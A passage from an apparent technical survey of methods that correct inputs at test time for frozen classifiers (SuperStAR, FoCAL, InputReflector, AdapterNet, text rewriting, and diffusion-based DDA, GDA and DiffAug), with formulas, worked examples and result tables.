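where $V$ is a set of clean validation images, $V_0$ is the corrupted batch and $V_t$ is the batch after $t$ operations. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. If each set of images is a pile of earth, $W$ measures how far the earth must travel, on average, to turn one pile into the other. A good estimate for full-sized images would take a huge sample, so SuperStAR first compresses each image to 5,000 numbers with a random projection. The projection can make two sets look closer together than they are, but never further apart.

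The second term is meant to discourage drastic changes. It uses SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. $L$ is zero if the similarity is at least 0.994 and $\log(1 - \text{SSIM})$ otherwise. As printed, the formula penalises any noticeable change, but it penalises large changes less than small ones: the penalty is $2.3\lambda$ at a similarity of 0.9 and only $0.7\lambda$ at 0.5. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the formula against the published code.

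Moving a batch closer to clean images is useful only if accuracy rises as the distance falls. Lin and colleagues call a batch operable if accuracy and distance have a negative linear correlation across a series of transformations. Measuring that correlation requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have, so they use a decision tree to predict it from the same three numbers. They trained the tree on six labeled substitute corruptions. Given one operable and one inoperable batch, it ranks them correctly about 80% of the time.

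In deployment, SuperStAR then

1. measures the distance $w_0$ between the batch and the clean validation set
2. stops if the decision tree predicts that the batch is inoperable
3. applies the operation that the policy picks and measures the new distance $w_i$
4. stops, and discards this last operation, if $w_i \ge \beta w_{i-1}$ or $w_i \le \alpha w_0$
5. otherwise keeps the operation and goes back to step 2, up to a maximum of five operations.

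Steps 2 and 4 are the two stopping rules. For ImageNet-C, $\beta$ is 0.995 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. Suppose the distance starts at 100. The first operation lowers it to 96 and the second to 93, so SuperStAR keeps both. The third lowers it only to 92.8, which is above the threshold of $0.995 \times 93 \approx 92.5$, so SuperStAR drops the third operation and applies the first two to the batch.

The $\alpha$ condition is meant to prevent overprocessing, so it would have stopped the process even if the third operation had lowered the distance to 89. It also guards against shifts that changed the content of the images, where moving closer to the clean set could erase that content.

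The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without special augmentation, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | With SuperStAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.1 | 43.4 |
| Shot noise | 28.6 | 42.8 |
| Impulse noise | 26.6 | 39.4 |
| Speckle noise | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| Contrast | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| Brightness | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Snow | 30.5 | 29.3 |

The gains on noise are large, but half the transformations in the library target noise. The average gain over all 19 corruption types is about 2.8 points. Nine types, including every kind of blur, showed no change because SuperStAR applied no transformation to them. Networks trained with augmentation gained less on noise.

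SuperStAR also has to wait for a batch of images, because a distance between distributions is not very informative when computed from only a few. One published example uses 1,000 images.

### FoCAL: the most typical version of one image

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, work on one image at a time. Their method, FoCAL, is a form of canonicalisation, which maps all transformed versions of an input to one standard version. Given a photograph of a chair at an unknown angle, FoCAL makes eight copies turned by multiples of 45°, scores each for how typical it looks, and passes the best one to the frozen classifier $f$:

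$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} E(t(x)), \qquad y = f(t^*(x)).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations and $E$ is the energy, a score that is low for typical images. If someone turns the photograph by 90° before FoCAL receives it, the eight candidates are the same, so FoCAL selects the same one and the predicted label does not change. This holds for any energy function, but a useless one might select the upside-down chair every time, and the classifier would then be consistently wrong.

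The argument also requires that the transformation can be undone. Rotation nearly meets this condition (cropping loses the corners), but a change of viewpoint doesn't, because a photograph of a chair's front doesn't show its back. For viewpoints, FoCAL uses a generative model to fill in the missing parts, and the result is only approximately invariant.

The energy combines two pretrained networks. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text. With $f_c(x)$ as the match between image $x$ and the name of class $c$,

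$$E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \alpha \cdot \underset{c}{\text{mean}}\, f_c(x) - \beta \cdot \max_c f_c(x).$$

This energy is low when the image matches one class well and the others badly. Suppose there are three classes, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the values used in most of the experiments. An upright chair scores 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08 on the three class names, so its energy is $0.16 - 0.15 = 0.01$. The same chair on its side scores 0.20, 0.14 and 0.14, so its energy is $0.16 - 0.10 = 0.06$, and FoCAL picks the upright version.

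The other network is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise. FoCAL adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the candidate and measures how badly the generator predicts it:

$$E_{\text{diff}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the candidate with the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. The prediction tends to be better for images that resemble the generator's training data. The full energy is a weighted sum,

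$$E_{\text{FoCAL}} = \gamma_1 E_{\text{CLIP}} + \gamma_2 E_{\text{diff}}.$$

In a test on rotated images, the sum gave the correct angle 89.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the diffusion term alone and 68.9% for CLIP alone. Singhal and colleagues still used only the CLIP term for the ImageNet and CIFAR results below, to save computation. FoCAL needs no training, but it does need a small set of labelled images, which they used to tune the weights to maximise accuracy.

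FoCAL can raise accuracy only if three assumptions hold. At least one candidate must look like the data on which the classifier does well, the energy must be lower for such candidates than for the others, and the classifier must be most accurate on data of this kind. All three are plausible for everyday photographs, since CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from images on the internet. They are much less safe for microscope slides, where the most typical image by internet standards may look nothing like the hospital's source data.

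Eight rotations are few enough to score one by one. Colour correction has two continuous settings, so FoCAL uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and then tries the values with the greatest expected improvement. It typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 evaluations, although the main colour and contrast tests used only 35 and 12, respectively.

In those tests, which used CLIP as the classifier, FoCAL raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 points on images with shifted colours and 4.1 points on images with changed contrast. For the most extreme shifts, the gains were nearly 15 and 12 points. However, FoCAL does not correct colour accurately, because it searches for a typical picture, which may have a warm tint. On a benchmark for estimating the colour of the light, its median error was 6.4°, compared with 1.3° for a specialised method from 2017.

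Singhal and colleagues compared FoCAL on rotated images with PRLC, a 2023 canonicaliser that must be trained for each dataset. They used three small-image datasets and two classifiers that had been trained together with PRLC, which should have favoured PRLC. FoCAL scored higher in all six combinations, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, PRLC reached 82.2% and FoCAL 84.4%, while a system given the true angle reached 85.5%. On ImageNet, on which PRLC had not been trained, FoCAL's lead grew to between 3 and 11 points. A preliminary test on rotated CIFAR-10 images gave 72.0% with augmentation alone, 72.1% with FoCAL alone and 73.2% with both.

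The viewpoint results are the most striking but require the most careful interpretation. TRELLIS, a generative model, builds a three-dimensional object from the photograph, and FoCAL chooses among views of it. On a collection of digital 3D objects, this raised accuracy on the worst viewpoints from 12.0% to 62.0%. On frames from real videos in which the classifier gave the true label a probability below 0.3, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%.

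But because these frames were chosen for the classifier's poor performance on them, almost any change will help. Rotating them by a random angle raised accuracy to 38.8%, so about three quarters of the gain required no scoring. Always using one fixed view of the TRELLIS object gave 45.9%, so FoCAL's choice of view added 3.6 points. The 3D objects offer better evidence for the scoring. Averaged over easy and hard viewpoints, a single view chosen by FoCAL gave 79.5% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for a random view.

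### InputReflector: a training example in place of the input

InputReflector, a 2022 tool that Xiao, Lin and colleagues present in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, goes further and replaces the input altogether. It first checks whether an input needs correction. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings measures how different the images are. The network trains on ordinary images, blurred copies and copies blurred beyond recognition. It learns to place the blurred copies farther from the ordinary images, and the unrecognizable copies farther still.

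For a new input, InputReflector finds the distance $d$ to the nearest training image and compares it with two thresholds, $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$, which come from the distances of held-out source images:

- if $d < K_{\text{in}}$, the input is ordinary and goes to the frozen classifier
- if $d > K_{\text{out}}$, the input is unlike anything in training and InputReflector alerts a person
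- otherwise the input is a deviating one, which InputReflector corrects.

To correct a shifted input, InputReflector uses a second network to compute a different embedding, in which images with the same label lie close together. It then finds the nearest training image in this embedding and outputs that image's label. In one example, the classifier mistakes a brightened "7" with thick strokes for a "1", but the nearest training image is a "7".

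InputReflector never passes the substitute to the frozen classifier. For deviating inputs, it acts as a second classifier that replaces the first, so it falls between input correction and prediction correction. Both of its networks also reuse the classifier's internal layers, so it can't be added to a classifier available only through a web service.

Xiao and colleagues tested InputReflector on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with three networks and six alterations: blur, brightness, contrast, zoom, rotation and shear. On a mixture of ordinary and altered images, it raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 80.1%. Data augmentation, which retrained the classifier on blurred copies, reached 79.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Individual results varied more. On zoomed digits, InputReflector scored 90.4% against 83.3% for augmentation with one network,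 but 85.9% against 90.5% with another.

The starting figure of 49.3% is low by design because the experimenters increased the alteration of each image until the classifier began to fail. It therefore got nearly all the altered images wrong and scored about half its usual 92%. A real stream of mildly altered images would leave less room for improvement. The competing method was also weak, since blurred copies are a much narrower form of augmentation than AugMix.

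InputReflector did better than retraining when the extra training data contained adversarial examples, which are made to fool the classifier. Retraining a ResNet-20 on these and blurred copies reduced its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 81.6% to 75.4%. InputReflector, given the same data, scored 83.0%.

### AdapterNet: a correction learned from labels

The methods so far choose a correction from a list. If the new site can supply labelled images, a program can learn the correction directly. *AdapterNet* (Hazan, Shoshan and colleagues, 2018) puts a small adapter network in front of a frozen VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, and trains only the adapter. The ordinary classification error passes back through the frozen classifier to the adapter, which learns whatever change to the image makes the classifier right more often. Training the adapter requires neither the original training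 data nor a measure of distance.

The adapter has five layers, each of which computes a pixel's new red, green and blue values from its old ones alone. It therefore has at most 60 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise images. Before training, Hazan and colleagues set these numbers so that the adapter left every image unchanged. With the usual random starting values, it failed to learn at all.

They simulated two new cameras, one that rotates all colours by 150° around the colour wheel and one that distorts the brightness of each colour channel. They trained the adapter on 40,000 labelled images and tested it on 5,000 others, with the following results.

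| Accuracy of VGG16 (%) | Rotated colours | Distorted brightness |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 48.2 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning the last two layers | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| AdapterNet | 63.1 | 61.9 |

Accuracy on the original images was 65.5%, so the adapter recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning did worse partly because it changed only the last layers, which combine features that earlier layers have already extracted from the wrong colours. Hazan and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning the first layers or the whole network, which would have been a fairer test. The simulated faults also suited the adapter, since both change each pixel's colour independently. This adapter could not sharpen a blurred image, because that requires information from neighbouring pixels, though a larger one might.

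People can look at the adapter's output, which is a practical advantage. Here the corrected photographs had realistic colours, though not always the original ones, and somewhat more contrast.

### Rewriting text for a frozen classifier

Text classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar data. Song, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, trained the language model T5 to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. It scored 90.1% on other Amazon reviews but between 47.7% and 76.1% on three other text collections. A version that detected toxic comments fell from 90.6% to 65.8% on one new collection and 47.0% on another.

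Denoising has no obvious equivalent for sentences, so a second language model corrects the input by rewriting it in the style of a few examples of source text. The frozen classifier labels several rewrites, and the system combines the predictions. In one example, a film review complains that the film "gives tastelessness a bad rap". One rewrite changes this to a complaint about a product that gives poor quality a bad reputation, which reads much more like an Amazon review and is just as negative.

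Rewriting a text can change its label. An earlier method, in-context rewriting, used the instruction "change the details of the text if necessary", which may lead the model to copy the opinion of the examples as well as their style. Song and colleagues separate background features, such as tone and sentence structure, from semantic features, which determine the label, and their prompt allows changes only to background features. For toxicity detection, the prompt requires the model to keep every insult word for word and soften nothing. They report that, with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat unconstrained rewriting at the same model size and computing budget.

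The division is less clean in practice. One of their sample rewrites adds a warning not to waste money, which the original review didn't contain. The addition is harmless there because the review was already negative. But style can also be evidence. Sarcasm depends on tone, so a rewrite that makes a sarcastic compliment sound sincere changes its label even if it keeps every fact. Rewriting also can't recover accuracy that the classifier lost because the new texts discuss unfamiliar subjects.

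### How corrections lower accuracy

A corrector can pick the wrong operation. SuperStAR reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on snowy images from 30.5% to 29.3%, and accuracy also fell slightly on frost and spatter. Its decision tree had flagged fewer than 1% of the snowy images as inoperable. A likely reason is that scattered flakes affect brightness, standard deviation and entropy much as noise does, so the tree can't distinguish snow from noise using those three measures. On small images with impulse noise, SuperStAR reduced the accuracy of a network trained with NoisyMix from 79.7% to 76.1%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the decision tree.

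A cautious stopping rule can also reject useful corrections. Local contrast adjustment would have raised an AugMix-trained network's accuracy on fog by about 4 points, and the policy chose it from the library, but the stopping rule discarded it. Looser thresholds would permit more corrections of this kind, but also more mistakes like the one on snow. A larger library could offer more corrections, but every added operation gives the policy more sequences to explore in training. FoCAL leaves the choice of transformations to its user, so it can't correct poor lighting if the user offers only rotations.

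A correction can also discard the information that separates the classes. If FoCAL can rotate images by 180°, a handwritten 6 that looks exactly like an upside-down 9 produces the same candidates as that 9. FoCAL must then give both digits the same label, so it always gets at least one wrong. As with augmentation, the allowed rotations should be limited to those that leave the label unchanged. Denoising can similarly remove fine texture, such as fur or fabric, that distinguishes one class from another. Even the correct transformation can lower accuracy. When Singhal and colleagues undid rotations of ImageNet photographs using the true angle, ResNet-50 scored 70.8% instead of its usual 73.3%, because rotating and cropping had removed the corners.

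The most common failure in practice may be correcting inputs that were fine. FoCAL has this problem with upright photographs.

| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Upright, uncorrected | Upright, FoCAL | Rotated, uncorrected | Rotated, FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

For ResNet-50, FoCAL costs 8.9 points on upright images and gains 13.4 on randomly rotated ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the share of rotated images is above

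$$\frac{8.9}{8.9 + 13.4} \approx 40\%.$$

The break-even share is about 35% for the vision transformer and 22% for CLIP. Few cameras produce that many rotated photographs, so most systems would need a check that lets normal inputs through uncorrected. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues told upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy by comparing the energy of the input with that of copies turned 90° each way. Such a check would avoid many needless corrections, but perhaps not the worst ones, because it uses the same energy as the correction and will tend to misjudge the same images.

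InputReflector includes a check of this kind, and its test results show that the task is hard. At the default thresholds, it caught 75.5% of deviating inputs. With a threshold set to catch 95% of deviating inputs, it recognised only 54% of ordinary inputs as ordinary and would have sent the rest for correction.

Before deployment, the owner of a frozen classifier can run the original labelled test set through the corrector to measure any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On ImageNet, SuperStAR left clean images unchanged, and accuracy stayed at 74.5%. As with retraining, the comparison should also cover each class separately.

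## Correcting inputs with diffusion models

SuperStAR and FoCAL can only apply operations from a predefined list. This is a serious limit when a corruption has destroyed detail, because no filter can restore it. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise, can at least fill in plausible detail. If it was trained on source data, it has learned what source images generally look like, so nobody needs to specify the corruption in advance. The methods below use a diffusion model to redraw the image, whereas FoCAL used one only to score candidate images.

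### How a diffusion model works

Training begins by spoiling images. The program takes a source image $x_0$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ that has a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As the step $t$ goes from 0 to $T$, often 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0. The photograph is slightly grainy after the early steps and almost pure noise after the last one. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, each pixel is half its original value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

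The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and training adjusts its weights to minimise the squared error in its noise prediction, $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$. Training needs no labels, but the network still has to learn what images look like, because it can't separate noise from fur without learning what fur looks like.

Solving the first formula for $x_0$ turns the predicted noise into an estimate of the original image:

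$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

When $x_t$ is very noisy, this estimate is blurry because many different photographs could lie under the noise, and the best single guess is roughly their average. Generators therefore work in small steps. They start from pure noise, remove a little of the noise the network predicts, usually add a smaller amount of fresh noise, and predict again. The picture gradually settles into one image.

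### DDA step by step

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, start this process from a shifted image instead of pure noise. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation or DDA, uses a diffusion model and a classifier that both trained on source data, and it leaves both unchanged in use. For each input, DDA

1. adds noise up to a chosen step $N$
2. removes the noise step by step
3. after each removal, pulls the coarse structure of the picture back towards the input
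4. classifies both the input and the result and averages the two predictions.

Adding noise to a corrupted image hides the corruption, even if the image is already noisy. Suppose a corruption changes one pixel by 0.2. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the change shrinks to 0.14, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the change is undetectable. The denoiser then receives an input very similar to a noised source image and restores it as one.

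Broad changes survive the added noise much better. If the corruption shifts a whole patch of 32 by 32 pixels by 0.2, the average over the patch still shifts by 0.14, but the noise in that average is only $0.71/32 \approx 0.022$. More noise hides larger patterns, in the object as well as in the corruption. The denoiser keeps the corruption as part of the picture if there is too little noise, but too much hides the shape of the dog's ears along with the grain, and the denoiser then generates an animal that may belong to another class.

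For severe corruptions the noise has to be heavy. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, put the minimum at step 500 of 1,000. At that level the class is at risk, which is why DDA needs its third step. After each denoising step has proposed an image $\hat{x}^g_{t-1}$, DDA corrects it:

$$x^g_{t-1} = \hat{x}^g_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t} \big\lVert \phi_D(x_0) - \phi_D(\hat{x}^g_0) \big\rVert_2.$$

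Here $x_0$ is the shifted input and $\hat{x}^g_0$ is the current estimate of the final image. The filter $\phi_D$ shrinks an image by a factor $D$ and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail and keeps outlines and large areas of colour. The gradient is the direction of pixel change that most increases the difference between the two filtered images, so subtracting it makes them more alike. The constant $w$ sets the strength of this correction. Gao and colleagues use $D = 4$ and $w = 6$.

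Noise and guidance work much better together than separately. With ResNet-50 on images with shot noise, accuracy was 19.5% after adding and removing noise without guidance, 20.7% after starting from pure noise with guidance, and 48.7% after adding and removing noise with guidance. The best filter setting varies with the corruption. Raising $D$ from 4 to 8 loosens the guidance, which increased accuracy on elastic distortion from 32.3% to 41.6% but reduced accuracy on shot noise to 40.4%. DDA's published results use one setting throughout, but a site that knows which corruption affects its images could tune $D$ to it.

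Finally, DDA picks the class $c$ with the highest average probability,

$$\arg\max_c \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_c + p^g_c\big),$$

where $p_c$ comes from the uncorrected input and $p^g_c$ from the corrected one. Strictly speaking, this last step is prediction correction. It is also responsible for much of DDA's success.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruption types at severity level 5. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer image networks than ResNet-50, and T and B mark their smaller and larger versions.

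| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| MEMO | 24.7 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| DiffPure | 16.8 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 32.7 |
| DDA, corrected image only | 28.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
| DDA with averaging | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 49.4 |

DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7% and ConvNeXt-B's from 45.6% to 49.4%. Better classifiers gain less but still improve. Versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B pretrained on a much larger image collection gained 2.9 and 3.7 points.

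For ResNet-50, averaging the two predictions raised accuracy only 1.3 points above that of the corrected image alone. For the two larger networks, the corrected image alone was worse than the uncorrected one, and DDA improved accuracy only because it averaged. Averaging helps when the errors in two predictions differ, and the two images have lost different information. Picking the more confident of the two predictions worked almost as well, at 49.2% for ConvNeXt-B. Blending the two images before classification was worse, especially for ResNet-50, which scored 23.8%.

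MEMO, which adjusts the weights separately for each input, helped ResNet-50 but lowered the accuracy of three of the four newer networks. DiffPure lowered the accuracy of every network. It is designed to remove adversarial perturbations, which are deliberately small, so it adds noise only up to step 150 and does not guide the result towards the input. That much noise destroys some of the object's detail without removing a severe corruption. Gao and colleagues also tried DiffPure with averaging, but DDA without averaging still did better on average.

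### Where Tent does better

Tent, which updates weights batch by batch, is more competitive than either, but only under favourable conditions. DDA processes each image separately, so its accuracy doesn't depend on image order or batch size.

| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Tent, one corruption at a time, shuffled batches of 64 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
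| Tent, one corruption at a time, shuffled single images | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 |
| Tent, one corruption at a time, batches of 64 in class order | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Tent, mixed corruptions, shuffled batches of 64 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 47.4 |

Tent beat DDA by 8 to 11 points on all three networks when given shuffled batches of 64 with a single type of corruption. But Tent did worse than no adaptation when given single images or images sorted by class. Sorted data are common in practice. For example, a laboratory that processes one clinic's samples in the morning and another's in the afternoon produces long runs of similar cases.

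The comparison on mixed corruptions is harder to interpret. In their main results, Gao and colleagues report that Tent, with shuffled batches of 64, scores 44.1% on Swin-T and 51.9% on ConvNeXt-T, beating DDA on both, but 3.9% on ResNet-50. The appendix describes these figures as online results, but they match its results for an offline version of Tent, which adapts to the entire test set before it classifies anything. A live service can't do this because it has to answer as images arrive. The online version, in the last row of the table, beat DDA on ConvNeXt-T but not on Swin-T.

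Gao and colleagues also modified Tent. They added a term that discourages it from assigning everything to one class, and they let it change all weights except those of the final layer, because newer networks often lack the normalisation layers that Tent normally adjusts. They did not tune it for each stream, which would require labels, and its accuracy depended strongly on the learning rate. An owner with a steady stream, one persistent fault and large mixed batches may still prefer Tent, although the classifier would no longer be frozen.

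### Fog and contrast

DDA's gains come mostly from noise and other fine-grained corruptions. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024) reran DDA on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer and listed the accuracy for each corruption type.

| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, uncorrected | 5.7 | 22.2 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, DDA image only | 46.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
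| ResNet-50, DDA with averaging | 44.9 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| Vision transformer, uncorrected | 51.8 | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Vision transformer, DDA image only | 54.6 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| Vision transformer, DDA with averaging | 58.4 | 59.0 | 47.4 |

On fog, using the corrected image alone lowered the vision transformer's score by 47 points. The patch calculation above explains part of this drop. Fog is a broad, smooth change, so it survives the added noise, and the guidance then preserves it as coarse structure. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model's training data may have included foggy photographs, in which case the model may treat fog as a normal part of an image and leave it in place.

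That would explain why fog stays, but accuracy also falls, probably because fog and low contrast leave the object very faint. If a corruption shrinks all differences between pixels to a fifth of their size, noise that would only roughen a normal photograph wipes out the object's edges. The denoiser then produces a hazy scene with a different object in it.

Denoising can also make frost worse. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows a frosted photograph of a European fire salamander. ResNet-50 labels it a garden spider, but the correct class is among its top five predictions. After DDA denoises the image, the frost pattern is stronger, ResNet-50 labels it "spider web", and the correct class is no longer in the top 25.

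Averaging limits such damage because a spoiled image often produces an uncertain prediction. Suppose the classifier's top class for a photo of a dog in fog is "dog", at 0.40. The diffusion model redraws the photo as a grey smear, for which the top class is "spider web" at 0.20 and "dog" gets 0.05. The averages are about 0.23 for "dog" and 0.10 for "spider web", so the final prediction is still "dog". If the smear had produced "spider web" at 0.90, the final prediction would have been wrong. Such confident errors are common enough that the vision transformer still lost 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast after averaging.

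*Two Simple Principles for Diffusion-Based Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) also describes diffusion methods as ineffective on blur, although it reports that its own method, which tries to change each image as little as possible, has better average accuracy than earlier diffusion methods.

### What redrawing does to good images

A diffusion model regenerates every image it receives, including those that need no correction. Gao and colleagues found that the results looked almost identical to the originals, apart from some detail the model added beside a peacock. However, correction can still lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images. When Guo and colleagues passed clean ImageNet images through DDA's correction with noise up to step 500, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B dropped from 83.9% to 65.1%. With the maximum amount of noise, it dropped to 41.5%.

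Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to differences, invisible to people, between the distribution of the diffusion model's output and the source distribution. Their method, SDA, fine-tunes the classifier on generated images that have gone through the same noising and denoising. This raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 65.1% to 70.6% in the step-500 test. However, the classifier is then no longer frozen, and most of the loss remains.

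Averaging the classifier's predictions for the original and corrected images prevents most of the accuracy loss that DDA causes on clean inputs. In tests by Sastry and colleagues, using DDA's corrected image alone reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 58.1%, but with averaging it was 74.4%. An owner who expects mostly clean inputs would still lose nearly two points on them.

Invented detail is a separate worry because it can mislead people as well as classifiers. Gao and colleagues warn that a generator may reproduce the biases of its training data and lose important attributes of the input. In medicine, for instance, it might erase a rare lesion because most source images show healthy tissue there. Staff can inspect the corrected image, but they cannot tell what is missing unless they also look at the original.

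### GDA: guidance from the classifier

DDA's guidance looks only at coarse structure. GDA, from Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replaces it with three losses, whose gradients adjust the image after each denoising step:

- The style loss uses CLIP, the network that matches images with text, to push the picture towards a phrase such as "real photo".
- The content loss compares small patches. Each patch of the new picture should resemble the patch at the same place in the input more than it resembles any other patch.
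- The marginal entropy loss makes 16 altered copies of the picture with AugMix, averages the classifier's predictions for them, and computes the entropy of the average, which is low when the predictions are confident and agree with one another.

GDA minimises the same entropy as MEMO, but by changing the image rather than the classifier's weights. Unlike DDA, GDA uses the corrected image only if the classifier's prediction for it has lower entropy than the prediction for the original input.

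At severity level 5, GDA reached 31.8% with ResNet-50, compared with 29.7% for DDA. Its lead was 2.2 points with Swin-T and 0.6 with ConvNeXt-T. GDA's lead with ResNet-50 was larger in Tsai and colleagues' main ImageNet-C comparison, at level 3, but they ran DDA with 10 denoising steps in that comparison instead of its usual 50. In another level-3 test, Tent scored 43.9% and GDA 41.7%, even though Tent had batches of only 16 images and reset its weights after each batch.

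DDA handles changes of style unevenly, and GDA does better. On renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, sculptures and toys, ResNet-50 scored 37.0% uncorrected, 42.0% with DDA and 44.5% with GDA. On photographs repainted in artistic styles, DDA lowered Swin-T's accuracy from 27.3% to 18.8%, while GDA raised it to 32.3%. GDA's gain depends on all three of its losses. On the renditions, ResNet-50 scored only 37.7% without the style loss, 37.9% without the content loss and 39.4% without the entropy loss.

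The user must set a weight for each loss, and Tsai and colleagues used different weights for different benchmarks. For the renditions, they used the weights that scored highest on the benchmark itself. Raising the content weight by half cut accuracy from 44.5% to 39.8%, so a site without labelled images to tune on might get little of the gain. Computing the gradients also requires access to the classifier's internals, whereas DDA needs only its output probabilities.

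### DiffAug: one denoising step for training and for correction

DiffAug, by Sastry and colleagues, adds noise to an image and then takes only one denoising step. The result is the blurry one-step estimate described earlier, up to a change of scale. The same operation can be used for both data augmentation and input correction.

For data augmentation, DiffAug uses the denoised images as extra training images. It draws the noise level at random from the whole range and adds the classification loss on these images to the ordinary training loss. At high noise levels the label is often wrong, and a dog may come out looking like a building. Wrong labels would normally harm training, but these images are also visibly poor, so the network can learn to be less confident on images like them. Sastry and colleagues avoided multi-step denoising for training because it would produce a sharp, convincing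 building still labeled "dog".

As input correction, DiffAug makes nine versions of the input at noise levels from 50 to 450 out of 1,000 and averages the predictions for these and the input itself:

$$p(y \mid x_0) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} p_\phi(y \mid \hat{x}_t), \qquad S = \{0, 50, \dots, 450\}.$$

The table shows each use separately and both together.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, level 5 | ResNet-50, clean | Vision transformer, level 5 | Vision transformer, clean |
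|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.87 | 76.15 | 50.75 | 83.71 |
| Training with DiffAug | 20.87 | 75.95 | 52.78 | 83.59 |
| Correction with DiffAug | 27.12 | 71.43 | 48.25 | 80.43 |
| Both | 32.22 | 75.07 | 51.87 | 82.59 |

For ResNet-50, training gained 3.0 points on corrupted images, correction gained 9.3, and the two together gained 14.4, more than the sum of the separate gains. Correction alone lost 4.7 points on clean images, and adding training reduced that loss to about one point. The likely reason is that training exposes the network to images with the peculiar look that denoising produces. Guo and colleagues identified the same mismatch between denoised images and a classifier's training images, and addressed it in a similar way.

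For the vision transformer, correction lowered overall accuracy, and the best result came from training alone. The loss was due to fog and contrast. With the DiffAug-trained transformer, correction cut accuracy from 70.2% to 44.9% on fog and from 57.0% to 30.4% on contrast, but raised the average on the other 13 types from 51.1% to 54.1%. A check that recognised hazy images and left them uncorrected would have turned the overall loss into a gain, provided it made few mistakes.

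Sastry and colleagues also tested whether extra training alone could explain the improvement, a control that repair studies often omit. An AugMix-trained ResNet-50 scored 26.7% at level 5. Ten more epochs (passes through the training data) of AugMix raised this to 27.1%, while ten epochs with DiffAug raised it to 29.5%, so extra training explains little of the improvement. Using only the weaker half of the noise range gave 26.9%, no better than the control, while the stronger half gave 30.3%. The benefit on corrupted images apparently comes from the noisier training images, whose labels are the least reliable. The weaker half was more useful on renditions and stylised images, which is a reason to keep the whole range.

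### Later work

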